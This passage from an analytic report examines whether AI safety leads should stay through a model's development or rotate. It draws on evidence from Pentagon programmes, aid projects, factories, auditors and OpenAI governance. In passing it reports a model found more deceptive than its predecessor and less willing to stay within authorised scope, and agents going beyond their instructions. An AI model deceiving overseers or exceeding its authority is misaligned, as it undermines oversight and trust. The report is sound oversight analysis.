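He took data on major programmes from the same kind of official report that RAND used, covering 1997 to 2010. His measures of success included cost variance, the difference between what a programme cost and what it should have cost. He used multiple regression, a method for estimating the effects of several factors at once, to test whether managers' tenure and other attributes predicted the results. He also accounted for differences between types of weapon, such as ships and aircraft.

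None of the factors had a statistically significant correlation with programme results. Snider concluded that policymakers should look beyond the manager for the causes of poor results, and that a single career policy would not suit every manager.

RAND cites a 2008 thesis by Christina Rusnock, an Air Force officer, which found that space programmes whose managers stayed longer typically had lower cost growth. But RAND's own investigation of large cost increases in six major programmes did not identify managers' tenure as a cause.

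Snider's result is evidence against the idea that keeping managers a little longer would noticeably reduce cost overruns. It is weaker evidence about keeping one manager from beginning to end, because hardly anyone did that. Most managers stayed for two or three years, and in RAND's data, which overlap heavily with Snider's, only nine tenures lasted more than five years.

Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because a programme's results can affect how long its manager stays:

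- If the Pentagon removes managers from failing programmes, short tenures will go with bad results. Long tenure will then look beneficial even if it has no effect.
- If managers of successful programmes win early promotion, short tenures will go with good results. Long tenure will then look useless or harmful.
- If a milestone slips from 42 to 54 months and the manager has to wait for it, a long tenure will go with a late programme. The tenure rule itself creates this link.

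These effects could also cancel each other out and hide a real benefit. A more convincing study would compare programmes whose managers left for reasons unrelated to the programme, such as illness, with similar programmes whose managers stayed.

It would also help to know what the new manager inherited. A programme's costs may rise in its fifth year because of an estimate somebody made in its first. Blaming the current manager for that increase, or crediting a long-serving one for avoiding it, would misread the effect of tenure. Bovens's "orphaned decisions" make it harder to study that effect as well as to hold someone accountable.

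### What carries over to AI

A manager needs to stay in the job for much less time to see an AI model through than to see a weapon through. Among the managers in RAND's data who started before 2006 and lasted at least 180 days, about 95% were still in post after a year. If a model takes about six months to make, that year covers two development cycles, so the turnover that worried Congress would be fairly harmless for a single model. OpenAI's heads of Preparedness turned over much faster than the Pentagon's managers, lasting about seven months on average.

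An AI company would also have much less need for the waiver in the 2015 rule. Congress included it in case a weapon took too long for one person to see through, which is hardly a concern with a six-month model cycle. The company could reasonably ask a safety lead to stay from the start of Tern's training until its release, and expect most people who accepted the job to do so.

Asking someone to stay across several models is different from asking them to stay for one. With a release every two months, four years would cover about 24 models. The military record suggests that four-year commitments are hard to keep, since fewer than half of the managers who started before 2006 stayed even three years.

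The Pentagon's formula would not work if a company simply copied it. If the company released models every two months, some release would always fall within about a month of the four-year mark, so the milestone would add almost nothing to a plain four-year term. The company would do better to name a specific model and gate in the agreement.

Overlapping models also complicate this, since a lead who leaves after Tern's release abandons others partway through. The company could appoint a separate lead for each model, as the military does for each weapon, who could leave when that model is finished. Or it could make one person responsible for all of its models, like the Pentagon's new portfolio executives. That person would see problems that recur across models, but their leaving would always disrupt something, so the company would need a deputy who could take over at any time.

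The agreement's most useful feature for AI may be that it binds both the manager, who promises to stay, and the service, which promises not to move them. Unlike the military, an AI company can't order an employee to stay, but it can promise not to reassign a safety lead before a gate. Such a promise might have prevented some of the internal moves at OpenAI's Preparedness team.

Waivers need more care. In the military, the service that wants to move a manager also decides whether the circumstances are exceptional enough to justify a waiver. If an AI company's chief executive could waive a safety lead's agreement, he or she could remove a lead who was about to object to a release. Requiring the board to decide, and to give its reason in writing, would make that harder. It would also leave a record for the successor, who ought to know whether the last lead left over a disagreement about the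 model.

A company might offer a lead a bonus to stay, but it shouldn't tie that bonus to timely delivery, as the Pentagon now does with pay. In the earlier example, the lead would lose 3 by delaying Tern and could expect to lose at most 5 by going ahead. A bonus of 2 that depended on release would raise the loss from delay to 5, so even a lead who was certain to answer for any harm would no longer have a personal reason to delay. The company could instead pay the bonus when it makes a final decision to either release or cancel Tern.

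Snider's finding applies only partly to AI safety leads. Cost and schedule depend on budgets, suppliers and changing requirements, most of which a programme manager can't control. A safety lead's main contribution may be to remember one odd test result and ask about it before release, and average cost growth would not reflect that. But Congress and the Pentagon assumed for decades, before anyone tested it, that longer tenure must improve results because the reasoning sounded convincing. Snider's finding is still a warning against making the same assumption about safety leads.

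An AI company would also face a problem the Pentagon left unsolved, that staying in a post can hold back a career. A talented lead may turn down a better job to see Tern through, then find that job filled. The company could keep the new post open until the release decision, which would usually mean waiting a few months for a model rather than the years a weapon might take.

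## What do studies find when the person in charge changes?

The studies below, all from outside AI, cover aid projects, shops, software teams and factories, and mostly find somewhat worse results where people leave more often. The evidence on leaders is weaker than the evidence on ordinary staff because, as at the Pentagon, a project's failure can cause its leader to leave. The most convincing study, of factory workers, found that mobile devices broke down more often in later use if they were assembled in weeks when many workers had just quit, although every device had passed its tests.

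### How failing projects can create a false effect

In a made-up example, a company runs 100 projects, half of them sound and half troubled from the start. The sound ones fail 10% of the time and the troubled ones 60%, whoever leads them. Leaders leave 20% of the sound projects and 60% of the troubled ones, perhaps because they see failure coming or because the chief executive blames them for it.

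| | Troubled projects | Sound projects | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader changed | 30 | 10 | 19 | 48% |
| Leader stayed | 20 | 40 | 16 | 27% |

Changing the leader has no effect on the risk of failure, even though the totals show a failure rate 21 percentage points higher when the leader changes.

Researchers often try to solve this problem, called reverse causation, by comparing projects that looked equally healthy early on. This works if the early warnings identify every troubled project. If they identify only half, the false effect hardly shrinks among the projects with no warning, where 40% of those that changed leader fail, compared with 20% of the others.

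Looking only at leaders who left for unrelated reasons would avoid the problem, but few studies manage this.

### Leaders of aid projects

The World Bank, which lends to the governments of developing countries, has data on thousands of projects, including each one's team leader and final rating. *Good countries or good projects* (Denizer, Kaufmann and Kraay, 2013) used more than 6,000 projects evaluated between 1983 and 2011. Success varied much more within countries than between them, so a country's circumstances could not explain most of the variation. Projects also tended to do worse when their team leaders changed more often, according to a summary by Heinzel and Tobin in *Managing Turnover*.

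*Good Countries or Good Projects* (Bulman, Kolkma and Kraay, 2015) compares projects at the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank. Its analysis of manager turnover covers about 2,400 World Bank projects and 370 Asian Development Bank projects. It estimates how the chance of success varied with the number of managers per year of the project, controlling for factors such as the country's economic growth, the project's planned length and any early warning of trouble.

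World Bank projects with one more manager per year were 13 percentage points less likely to succeed. But an increase that large would more than triple the average of 0.44 managers per year. On a six-year project, one more manager in total would lower the predicted chance of success by about 2 percentage points.

The manager's record seemed to matter more. Projects had a 6-point higher chance of success when their manager's other projects had done one standard deviation better than average. If both figures reflected cause and effect, replacing a weak manager with a good one would usually be worth the disruption.

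At the Asian Development Bank, turnover had essentially no effect, even though managers stayed on a project for an average of only 1.6 years, compared with 2.9 at the World Bank. Bulman and colleagues speculate that poor performance causes more of the changes at the World Bank, while those at the Asian Development Bank happen for other institutional reasons. If so, some or all of the World Bank's 2 points could be a false effect like the one in the example.

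The early warnings only partly rule this out. World Bank managers gave 13% of projects a poor rating in their first half, and 86% of those went on to fail. Of the projects with no poor rating, 17% also failed, and these made up over half of all failures because far more projects were in this group. Some of them may have gone wrong only later. But the managers were rating their own work, and Bulman and colleagues think that many were too optimistic about it.

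Their turnover measure is also imperfect because it counts managers rather than changes of manager. A two-year project with one manager scores 0.5 managers per year, while a six-year project with two scores 0.33, even though only the six-year project changed managers. Adjusting for planned length and delays should correct much of this.

A further difficulty is that the World Bank seems to choose managers to suit the country (Limodio, 2016, *Manager Assignment and Project Returns*). If it sends strong managers to rescue weak projects, a change of manager could look harmful even when it helped.

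This objection applies less to changes on the borrower's side, because education ministers lose their posts through elections and reshuffles, which seldom have much to do with one World Bank project. A study from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, found that World Bank education projects did worse when the country had more education ministers during the project. The chance of a satisfactory result fell only slightly where the Bank's own staff supervised the project well. The study found no obvious sign that new ministers did harm by revising the projects. Still, a political crisis could bring down a minister and disrupt a project at the same time.

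The ministers are a useful comparison for some AI safety leads because both have authority over work that other people carry out. Good supervision from people who stay, such as an advisory committee or a long-serving deputy, might therefore partly make up for the loss of a safety lead. But World Bank supervisors work for a separate organisation with its own money at stake, whereas a deputy may depend on the new lead for promotion.

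### British officials in charge of major projects

The British government gives each major project a "senior responsible owner", an official who answers for the result. This role is close to the accountable person that some people want for each AI model. *First degree churn* (Sasse) reports that in 2016, only four of the 73 projects that had been in the government's portfolio since 2012 had kept the same owner, and more than half had had at least three.

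The Institute for Government's *Moving on* puts the cost of excessive staff turnover in the civil service at up to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity. It argues that the indirect costs are higher, and that changes of leader contributed to the troubles of Universal Credit, a large reform of welfare payments. A scheme for paying subsidies to farmers also became harder to carry out because it had four owners in three years, each with different priorities, according to a summary by Ireland's Institute of Public Administration (2019).

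These cases show how a change of leader can do damage, but they can't show how often it does. Of the 73 projects, 69 (about 95%) had changed owner. A failed project picked from that list would almost certainly have changed owner even if such changes were harmless, and so would nearly all the successful ones. The cases also don't rule out that a project's troubles drove its owners away.

Anyone investigating an AI incident could make the same mistake. If most models change safety lead during development, finding that a harmful model did so is weak evidence that the change caused the harm.

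### Turnover in the team

In *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover* (2020), Moon, Loyalka and colleagues studied a factory in China that made a premium mobile device for a large electronics company. They traced nearly 46 million devices to the week and assembly line they came from, then counted repairs and replacements over at least four years of use.

The factory paid its workers monthly, and many waited for payday before they quit. On average, 2.9% of a line's workers left in the week before the payday week and 9.3% in the week after it. Devices made in the high-turnover weeks after payday were 10.2% more likely to fail than those made in the low-turnover weeks before it. This is a relative increase, so if 5% of devices from the low-turnover weeks failed, about 5.5% of those from the high-turnover weeks would.

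Payday helps address reverse causation because it comes whether a line is doing well or badly. Moon and colleagues used it as an "instrumental variable", which changes the suspected cause but should affect the result only through that cause. The share of workers quitting was about 5.4 percentage points higher in the weeks after payday than in other weeks. They estimated that each extra percentage point raised later failures by 0.74% to 0.79%, which implies roughly 4% more failures in those weeks. The failures could not have made the workers quit, because no customer had used the devices yet.

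Payday might also affect the workers who stay, who could be tired or distracted afterwards, so Moon and colleagues also looked at the data without the weeks after payday. Lines that lost more workers still produced more devices that later failed, but the effect was smaller, at 0.2% to 0.4% per point. This result is weaker evidence that losing workers causes failures, because some other problem on a line that week might lead both to workers leaving and to poorer work.

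Machines ran the tests and reported only pass or fail, so inspectors' inexperience can't explain the finding. The faults were too slight for the tests to catch and appeared only with use. The electronics company monitored quality closely but had not noticed that it was connected to turnover. In the version published in 2022, Moon and colleagues put the associated costs at hundreds of millions of dollars.

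An AI company could have a similar problem if new staff preparing Tern's tests or safeguards made small mistakes that no later check was designed to find. The size of the effect doesn't carry over, because the study is about manual work on lines of about 300 people, many of whom left at once. It also provides no evidence about losing a leader.

Software teams are closer to AI work. In *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance*, Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009) studied an Indian software services company. Team familiarity is members' experience of working with each other. Drawing on the research, strategy+business' *Studying the Performance of Fluid Teams* recommends giving managers roles they have experience in and forming teams from people who have worked together before. Here too, causation could run the other way, because a company may keep successful teams together and break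 up the others.

Familiarity also shows why it is hard to separate the loss of a leader from other turnover. In a team of six, replacing any one person with a stranger breaks five of the 15 pairs, so a simple average over all pairs would fall by a third whether the stranger replaced the manager or the most junior engineer.

*Unpacking Team Familiarity* covers every software project that a large Indian firm completed over three years. It measures a manager's experience with the staff separately from the staff's experience with each other, and finds that they have different effects. Keeping either the safety lead or the engineers therefore may not make up for losing the other. Familiarity also helped more when people had gained it by working in the same place.

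### When turnover costs most and least

Turnover seems to do less harm where people follow set procedures, which a newcomer can learn without knowing everything the last person knew. *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (Ton and Huckman, 2008) used 48 months of data from the American stores of a large retail chain. Stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service on average, but the effect was weaker where managers kept closely to the chain's standards.

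The result could have other explanations. A poor store manager might both ignore procedures and drive staff away, or falling sales might make people leave. Four years of data can help separate the effect of turnover from lasting differences between stores, such as a bad location, but they can't rule out the possibility that a manager got worse during that time.

Too much turnover can hurt performance even when work follows set procedures. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019) followed 30 divisions of a single agency. For work that followed set rules closely, performance improved with turnover up to a point and then declined. More than 150 studies of employee turnover have found varied patterns, according to Zubanov's *Performance Costs and Benefits of Collective Turnover*. Zubanov examined two retail firms and found that one gained some benefit from turnover and the other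 none, and that turnover did more harm than good in both.

Procedures and records also help a successor only with the knowledge they contain. *Learning in World Bank Lending*, by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, found that routine progress reports covered a project's status and its compliance with the rules, but the templates had no space for what staff had learned. Team leaders picked up much of their practical knowledge on visits, including the strengths and weaknesses of the local managers, and a successor would not find it in the reports.

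It may help if someone who knows the project stays on. Across 2,785 World Bank projects, the number of team leaders leaving each project rose from about 0.4 a year in 2014 to 1.2 in 2023, which the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group calls alarming. But by 2023 the average project had 2.2 leaders at once. Departures with no overlapping co-leader averaged only about 0.1 a year. These figures show how often someone was there to brief the newcomer, but not whether the projects did better as a result.

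Surprise departures are probably worse than planned ones, because nobody has prepared for them. Heinzel and Tobin cite their own 2025 finding that unexpected changes of World Bank team leader were associated with poorer purchasing practices and more complaints to the Inspection Panel, which hears from people who believe a Bank project has harmed them. Reverse causation is a particular worry here because someone who leaves suddenly, unlike someone whose normal posting has ended, may be escaping a project that is going wrong.

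Heinzel and Tobin have designed an experiment to test several conditions together. World Bank staff would read about four imaginary projects that vary at random in six features, including whether the departure was planned, how good the handover was and how complex the project is. Heinzel and Tobin predict that turnover will do more harm on complex projects and less when the successor has worked in similar settings. The random variation rules out the possibility that failing projects cause the turnover. However, the answers will show only what staff expect to happen, and staff may share mistaken beliefs about turnover.

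When the leader changes during a project should also matter, but there is little evidence on this. Bulman and colleagues counted managers over a project's whole life, so a change in the second month had the same weight as one just before the end. Early in a project, a successor can find out most of what the previous leader had learned. A leader who leaves later takes more knowledge away, and there is less time to recover it. A change after the last important decision should do the least harm.

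### Which of these conditions hold in AI safety work

Some of the work on Tern resembles the retail chain's standard procedures. A new lead can rerun an automated hacking test and compare the score with the limit. It is much less routine to decide whether a strange result deserves more investigation or whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the previous lead's knowledge would be most useful for those decisions. Written rules also help a newcomer less when they change as often as Anthropic's policy has.

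The work is complex too, and much of it is new. If Heinzel and Tobin's predictions are right, changing the safety lead should do more harm than changing the manager of a routine project. A successor's experience of similar work may also help less than usual, because a new model can behave in ways that earlier ones did not.

Sasse's rule of thumb is that people take about a year to become fully productive in a new job. If each model takes six months to develop, a lead who arrives halfway through Tern's development will still be learning when the company releases Tern, and probably when it releases the next model. But the rule comes from ordinary office jobs, and someone promoted from within the safety team should need much less time.

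Overlap varies by case. OpenAI chose an insider as head of safety systems in July 2026, which is one of the more favourable conditions for a change of leader, but the other changes that month left fewer people who could fill the gaps.

The aid projects are the closest comparison for the safety lead, and the software teams are the closest for the engineers. Neither gives a figure an AI company could use. A 2-point drop in the chance of success on a six-year aid project might not matter much, but a similar rise in the chance of missing a dangerous ability in a frontier model could be very serious.

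### Measuring the effect at an AI company

Outsiders could not do a comparable study from the public record of safety posts described earlier. The record gives dates for only a few people and does not measure how well they judged the risks. Serious public incidents are a poor substitute for that measure because they are rare and have many causes.

Even with full access, a researcher would have too few models to learn much from comparing whole models. Suppose a company misses a serious fault in 20% of models whose lead stays and 30% of models whose lead changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this large difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would need about 290 models of each kind. A single company releasing one model every two months would take nearly a century to produce them.

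A company could learn more by following smaller events, as Moon and colleagues did with individual devices. Each time a test of Tern produced an unexplained result, staff would record the date, the person responsible and whether anyone had explained it by the next gate. The company could then compare results that were still unexplained when a lead left with similar results under a lead who stayed.

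A study of safety lead departures should concentrate on leads who left for reasons unrelated to the model, and count departures as well as concerns. If five leads each left with 40 open concerns, the 200 concerns would not be 200 independent tests, because one unusually good or bad handover could determine what happens to 40 of them. Several companies would probably have to pool their records for the results to mean much.

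## When is it better for someone new to decide?

Someone new is most useful at a gate when the decision depends on whether an earlier decision was wrong, because whoever made that decision has reasons not to see the mistake. Evidence from research teams and auditors, all of it from outside AI, suggests that it takes years for this advantage to outweigh what a newcomer doesn't know. This evidence supports changing a reviewer every few years more than changing Tern's safety lead between two gates.

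### Judging your own earlier decisions

Suppose Tern's safety lead let training continue after the model ignored an instruction in one test. Four months later, the tests before release show the model ignoring instructions more often. A newcomer only has to work out what these results mean, while the lead would also have to admit to misreading the first one.

People sometimes persist with a failing choice because they made it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), business students played an executive dividing research money between two parts of a company. Some chose which part to fund in the first round, while others were told that a predecessor had chosen. When the funded part did badly, the students who had chosen it gave it more money in the next round than those who had inherited the choice. The money was imaginary, but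 a new safety lead is in a position much like that of the students who inherited the choice.

In the earlier example, a lead who was certain to answer for the outcome would delay Tern, because releasing it had an expected loss of 5 and delaying it had an expected loss of 3. If commitment made the lead estimate the probability of harm at 2% instead of 5%, the lead's expected loss from release would fall to 2, and the lead would release Tern.

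A loss of independence can have the same effect even if the lead's estimate is accurate. A lead who guided Tern's training would expose their own mistake by blocking the model, so the loss from delay might be 6 instead of 3. Showing the evidence to a second person could correct a biased estimate but wouldn't fix this conflict of interest unless that person could also stop the release.

The lead's part in training can affect the tests as well. Someone who helped decide which bad behaviours to train out of Tern will naturally test for those behaviours. A newcomer may think of one that nobody had in mind during training.

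### The General Motors ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other General Motors (GM) cars could slip out of position while the car was moving. This cut the engine and power steering and stopped the airbags from inflating. GM's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, investigated for GM's board and reported in 2014. He found that Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, had approved it in 2002 although it turned more easily than GM's specification allowed. In 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger version but kept the old part number. He later said he did not remember doing so.

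Other engineers eventually noticed that the airbag failures were concentrated in cars from before the 2008 model year. They looked for a change that would explain this, but the part number had not changed and DeGiorgio did not tell them about any change. An expert working for the family of a woman who died in a Cobalt found the change in 2013 by comparing switches.

A different engineer in DeGiorgio's post might have re-examined the 2002 approval with less to lose. But that engineer would also have seen the same part number on both switches, so changing staff alone might not have revealed anything. Requiring a second person to approve the 2006 change would have been a more direct safeguard.

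The case also shows that changing investigators can do harm. Engineers who looked at the early complaints treated stalling as an inconvenience to customers, because they did not realise that the airbags depended on the switch. That classification remained after they were no longer involved. One engineer began tracking the airbag failures in 2007, and GM opened a formal investigation under another in 2011, but it did not issue the first recall until 2014. A Wisconsin state trooper had connected the switch to the airbags in 2007, and his report was in GM's files, but the investigators did not act on it.

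Changing one of Tern's safeguards but keeping the old version label would be an AI company's equivalent of the unchanged part number. Later testers would then be comparing two different safeguards without knowing it. Software can log such changes automatically, which makes them easier to trace than a new spring in a switch, if somebody reads the log.

### Research teams that stay together

People can also become less open to new information the longer they do the same work. Katz (1982), in *Project Performance and the Influence of Group Longevity*, argues that newcomers first learn how a group works, which can take a year or more in engineering. They can then attend to new ideas, but eventually settle into routines. The more often they have to justify an approach, the more attached to it they become, and they may never reconsider an alternative they once rejected. A safety lead justifies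 Tern's safeguards at every gate, so this could happen to any lead, however conscientious.

Katz tested the idea at an American company's research laboratory with 345 scientists and engineers. On one random day a week for 15 weeks, the staff listed everyone they had talked to about work. Nine senior managers rated the projects they knew on a seven-point scale. Katz then compared the ratings and conversations of 50 project groups with the average time each group's members had spent on the project. An earlier version, *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Communication and Project Performance* (Katz, 1980), describes the method in more detail.

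Performance was highest in groups whose members had averaged two to four years on the project. It was significantly lower below a year and a half and above five years, and none of the ten groups above five years was among the laboratory's better performers. Members of those ten groups also talked less to each other, to the company's other divisions and to outside experts. The drop was especially large in the kind of contact that mattered most for the group's work, such as contact with outside experts for research groups.

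The longer-running groups had older members, but time on the project still predicted performance after Katz controlled for age and years at the laboratory. Members of these groups did not seem less able either, since 13% of them rose to senior management posts in the laboratory over the next five years, compared with 15% from the groups in the middle range. Three earlier studies had also found that performance rose and then fell, peaking between 16 months and about four years.

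But Katz observed each group at only one stage of its life. Failing projects may have trouble attracting new members, in which case poor performance would cause long tenure. The managers might also have underrated groups that they and their colleagues seldom heard from.

If the timing were the same in AI, it would favour longer tenure at OpenAI, whose heads of Preparedness all left the post after well under two years. AI changes faster than the synthetic fibres that some of these groups worked on, so a safety lead's outlook might become dated in less than five years. But it would have to become dated very quickly to justify replacing the lead within a six-month model cycle.

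Replacing only the lead might not help much. Katz found that how much people communicated depended more on their group's average time together than on their own time in the group. A new lead who joins a long-standing team may pick up its habits.

### Why a newcomer who knows less can still help

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) uses a computer simulation to study how organisations learn. The simulated world has 30 facts, each either +1 or −1. Each of 50 people has a belief about every fact, which can be +1, −1 or 0 for no opinion. The organisation also has official beliefs, called the code, which all start at 0. For an AI company, one fact might be whether models behave the same way when they detect a possible test, and the code would be the company's safety framework and usual methods.

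In each round, people who disagree with the code may adopt the belief it contains. The code moves towards the majority view among the people who have more facts right than the code does. Eventually everyone agrees and learning stops, even on facts that everyone has wrong. If people adopt the code slowly, they disagree for longer and the beliefs they end up sharing are more accurate.

March then replaced some people at random in each round with newcomers whose beliefs were random. After 20 rounds, moderate turnover had made the code more accurate where people adopted it quickly, but turnover had made it less accurate where they adopted it slowly. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but occasionally one of them was right about something the code had wrong.

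Turnover mattered most when the world changed. March gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping in every round, so about six of the 30 changed every ten rounds. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose at first and then fell until it was no better than guessing. When about five of the 50 people were replaced each round, the code stayed moderately accurate.

Later versions of the model support a more limited conclusion. Rodan's *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* (2005) found that low levels of turnover helped. *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation* (Chanda, Ray and Mckelvey, 2018) found that slow adoption of the code stopped being an advantage when people started with many more wrong beliefs. Newcomers' different ideas may therefore help only if enough of those ideas are right.

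The simulation gives a good reason to have some new people on a safety team, especially when each new model may make old assumptions false. It gives a weaker reason to replace the lead, because March replaced ordinary members at random and nobody in the simulation can check a belief against reality, whereas Tern's lead can order another test. The result also depends on whom the company recruits, since newcomers who already agree with the code add little. A lead's protégé would therefore be a poor choice for getting a fresh view.

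### What happens when auditors rotate

Auditors check a company's accounts on behalf of investors. In the United States, the partner in charge of a public company's audit must hand over to another after five years. The concern is that a partner who has approved the accounts for years will be reluctant to challenge the client or admit to having missed something. The rule does not limit how long the finance chief, who prepares the accounts, can stay.

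Some evidence suggests that a new audit partner finds more errors. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans's *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (2017) found that companies discovered more errors in past accounts after a change of partner, although the rate of new errors did not change. This is what one would expect if the old partner had overlooked mistakes or been unwilling to reopen them.

A larger study, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, was less encouraging. It found that, on average, audit quality did not decline as partners stayed longer, and it found little sign that a new partner's fresh look helped. The study used confidential data from the US audit regulator for 2008 to 2014, covering 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 compulsory changes of partner, according to CPA Practice Advisor.

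The loss of knowledge showed in longer audits after a compulsory change of partner. Fees fell, however, and both effects reversed as the new partner gained experience. Some firms had the next partner shadow the current one before taking over. This may explain why quality held up, so the study does not show that an unprepared change would be harmless. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017) found in an earlier version, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, that early changes of partner and changes of audit firm were more disruptive than compulsory rotation. Changes were also more disruptive when several members of the audit team rotated together.

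The five-year limit on audit partners would be irrelevant at OpenAI, where safety leads leave long before that. The drawbacks of rotation are more relevant. A newcomer needs extra time at the first few gates, and the company should plan for it. An audit partner works for a separate firm, applies detailed accounting standards and sees roughly the same company each year. Someone reviewing an AI model has none of these advantages, so a new reviewer would probably take longer to become useful.

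### One-year terms at OpenAI

An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the one-year rotating terms for leaders of the Safety Advisory Group were meant to balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with "fresh and timely perspectives".

Katz estimates that a new chair from outside might spend most of the year learning the job. A chair who had already served as a member would need much less time, so the length of the term matters less than whom OpenAI chooses.

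Staggered terms would help if the members rotated too. Suppose the group had six members with one-year terms and replaced one every two months. At least three would always have served for six months or more, long enough to have followed Tern from the start of training. If all six changed in January, none would have followed the earlier work on a model that was halfway through its cycle.

Short terms can also make reviewers less independent. A member who hopes for reappointment has a reason not to annoy OpenAI's leaders, who can drop them at the end of the year without explanation. A longer, nonrenewable term would avoid both problems.

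### What the GPT-6.1 Astra decision shows

On 28 September 2026, less than three months after Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. This initially looks like a new safety lead making a decision that the previous one might have avoided.

OpenAI has not said who made the decision, which under its rules belonged to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designee. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes it to the company. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) traces it to concerns OpenAI's researchers had raised. Most likely, Altman or a designee acted on the safety staff's advice, but outsiders cannot tell whether Jain pressed for the decision or only announced it.

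The test results alone were a strong reason to scrap the launch. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better at finishing tasks without giving up, which Jain described as a trade-off with staying within its authorised scope. Somebody had to weigh the two, and a fresh view might have helped. But a fall in scores from one version to the next would have been obvious to an experienced lead too.

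OpenAI had already slowed its training in August, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported. The week before the Astra announcement, it paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions. Technology executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

Suppose that in these circumstances a new head of safety would have had a 90% chance of recommending that Astra be held back, and a long-serving one an 80% chance. The recommendation would then be only 1.125 times as likely from the new head, so it would be almost no evidence that newcomers decide differently. Jain was also not much of a newcomer, having come from within OpenAI's safety teams.

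OpenAI planned to find out why the model had become worse and to keep developing it, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. That work needed the same staff, because the people who trained the model would be best placed to trace the cause, even if someone else should judge whether they had fixed it.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, accepts the decision but objects to a private company making it. Companies have a financial incentive to offer the best model, and some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues instead that legal liability and the risk of losing users already push companies towards safety, and he points to Meta's own delay of its model Muse by several months, as Zee News reported. Both decisions show that a company can put safety ahead of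 a launch date, but not that it will when the evidence is less clear or a competitor is ahead. Rotating reviewers within the company does not change these incentives, because the new reviewer has the same employer.

### Should safety staff work inside research?

OpenAI moved its safety teams under research in July 2026 to involve them earlier, but critics objected that this left the teams with less power to block a launch, The Next Web reported. Early involvement also makes a team less independent, because the more it shapes Tern, the more of its own work it will judge before release.

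Suppose Tern, an invented AI model, has a serious fault. A safety team inside the research group is more likely to notice it, but a separate team is more likely to insist on stopping the release.

| Arrangement | Chance of noticing the fault | Chance of then stopping the release | Chance that the fault stops Tern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team inside research | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Separate safety team | 50% | 90% | 45% |
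| Team inside research, with a separate reviewer | 80% | 90% | 72% |

With these numbers, the first two arrangements are about equally good, and having both is much better. But the figure in the last row is right only if the team inside research passes on everything it notices. If it passed on only 60% of the faults it noticed, the chance of stopping Tern would be 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 43%, which is worse than either team alone. The reviewer therefore needs direct access to the test results, as well as the team's summary of them.

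### What departures spread and reveal

People who move between companies bring a different kind of fresh judgement. Dylan Scandinaro, who came to OpenAI from Anthropic, had seen how another developer handled similar risks and could question habits that OpenAI's staff took for granted. This benefit may be limited, because former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic and people at the two companies may share many assumptions. Someone who moves can also bring general methods, but confidentiality means they shouldn't bring the details of an unreleased model. The company they left loses those details if nobody wrote them down.

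Outsiders can learn things from a public resignation that the company would not tell them. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune later reported that his Superalignment team never received the 20% of the company's computing power it had been promised, which gave outsiders a specific commitment to ask about.

When Miles Brundage resigned that October, he said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for artificial general intelligence, and he cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. According to Obsolete, this suggested that OpenAI was restricting what he could say about the risks. If so, outsiders should not take the remaining staff's silence as a sign that they have no concerns.

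Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned publicly from Anthropic in September 2026. CBS News reported his warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In the debate that followed, the US vice-president and the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta spoke about how far companies should be responsible for safety. His warning drew far more attention than an internal memo could have. But because it was about the whole industry, it would not help a successor decide whether a particular model had passed a particular gate.

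A resignation also ends the critic's influence inside the company. Suppose four people in a safety team of ten have serious doubts about Tern and two of them resign in protest. The share of doubters falls from 40% to 25% just before the release decision, and the two who remain have fewer allies. The public learns that something may be wrong, but the people deciding on Tern hear fewer objections. A channel to the board would let a worried lead give a warning without resigning. If the board ignores such warnings, resigning may be the only way left to make them known.

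### A continuing lead and a rotating reviewer

A company can get much of the benefit of a newcomer without losing the safety lead. The lead would stay with Tern from training to release, keep track of open concerns and recommend whether to go ahead. A separate reviewer who had no part in training Tern and did not report to the head of research would examine the same evidence. The reviewer should read the test results before the lead's conclusions, because it is hard to look at evidence afresh after reading somebody else's explanation.

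The reviewer would need the power to order more tests and to refuse sign-off. If the chief executive alone could overrule a refusal, the reviewer would only be advising, so a release over the reviewer's objection should require the board's approval. The board should also appoint the reviewer, since a chief executive could choose a lenient one.

A single term of about two years would fit the evidence better than a one-year renewable term. It would give the reviewer time to learn the job and see several models through, and would end well before the five years at which Katz's groups had declined. The next reviewer could shadow the current one for the last few months, as some audit partners do. The company should avoid changing the lead and the reviewer at the same time.

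The lead and the reviewer might each rely on the other to find the fault, as can happen when several people hold vetoes. To prevent this, the company could hold the lead accountable for whether the evidence was complete and the reviewer for questioning it properly. Whoever approved the release would still be accountable for the decision.

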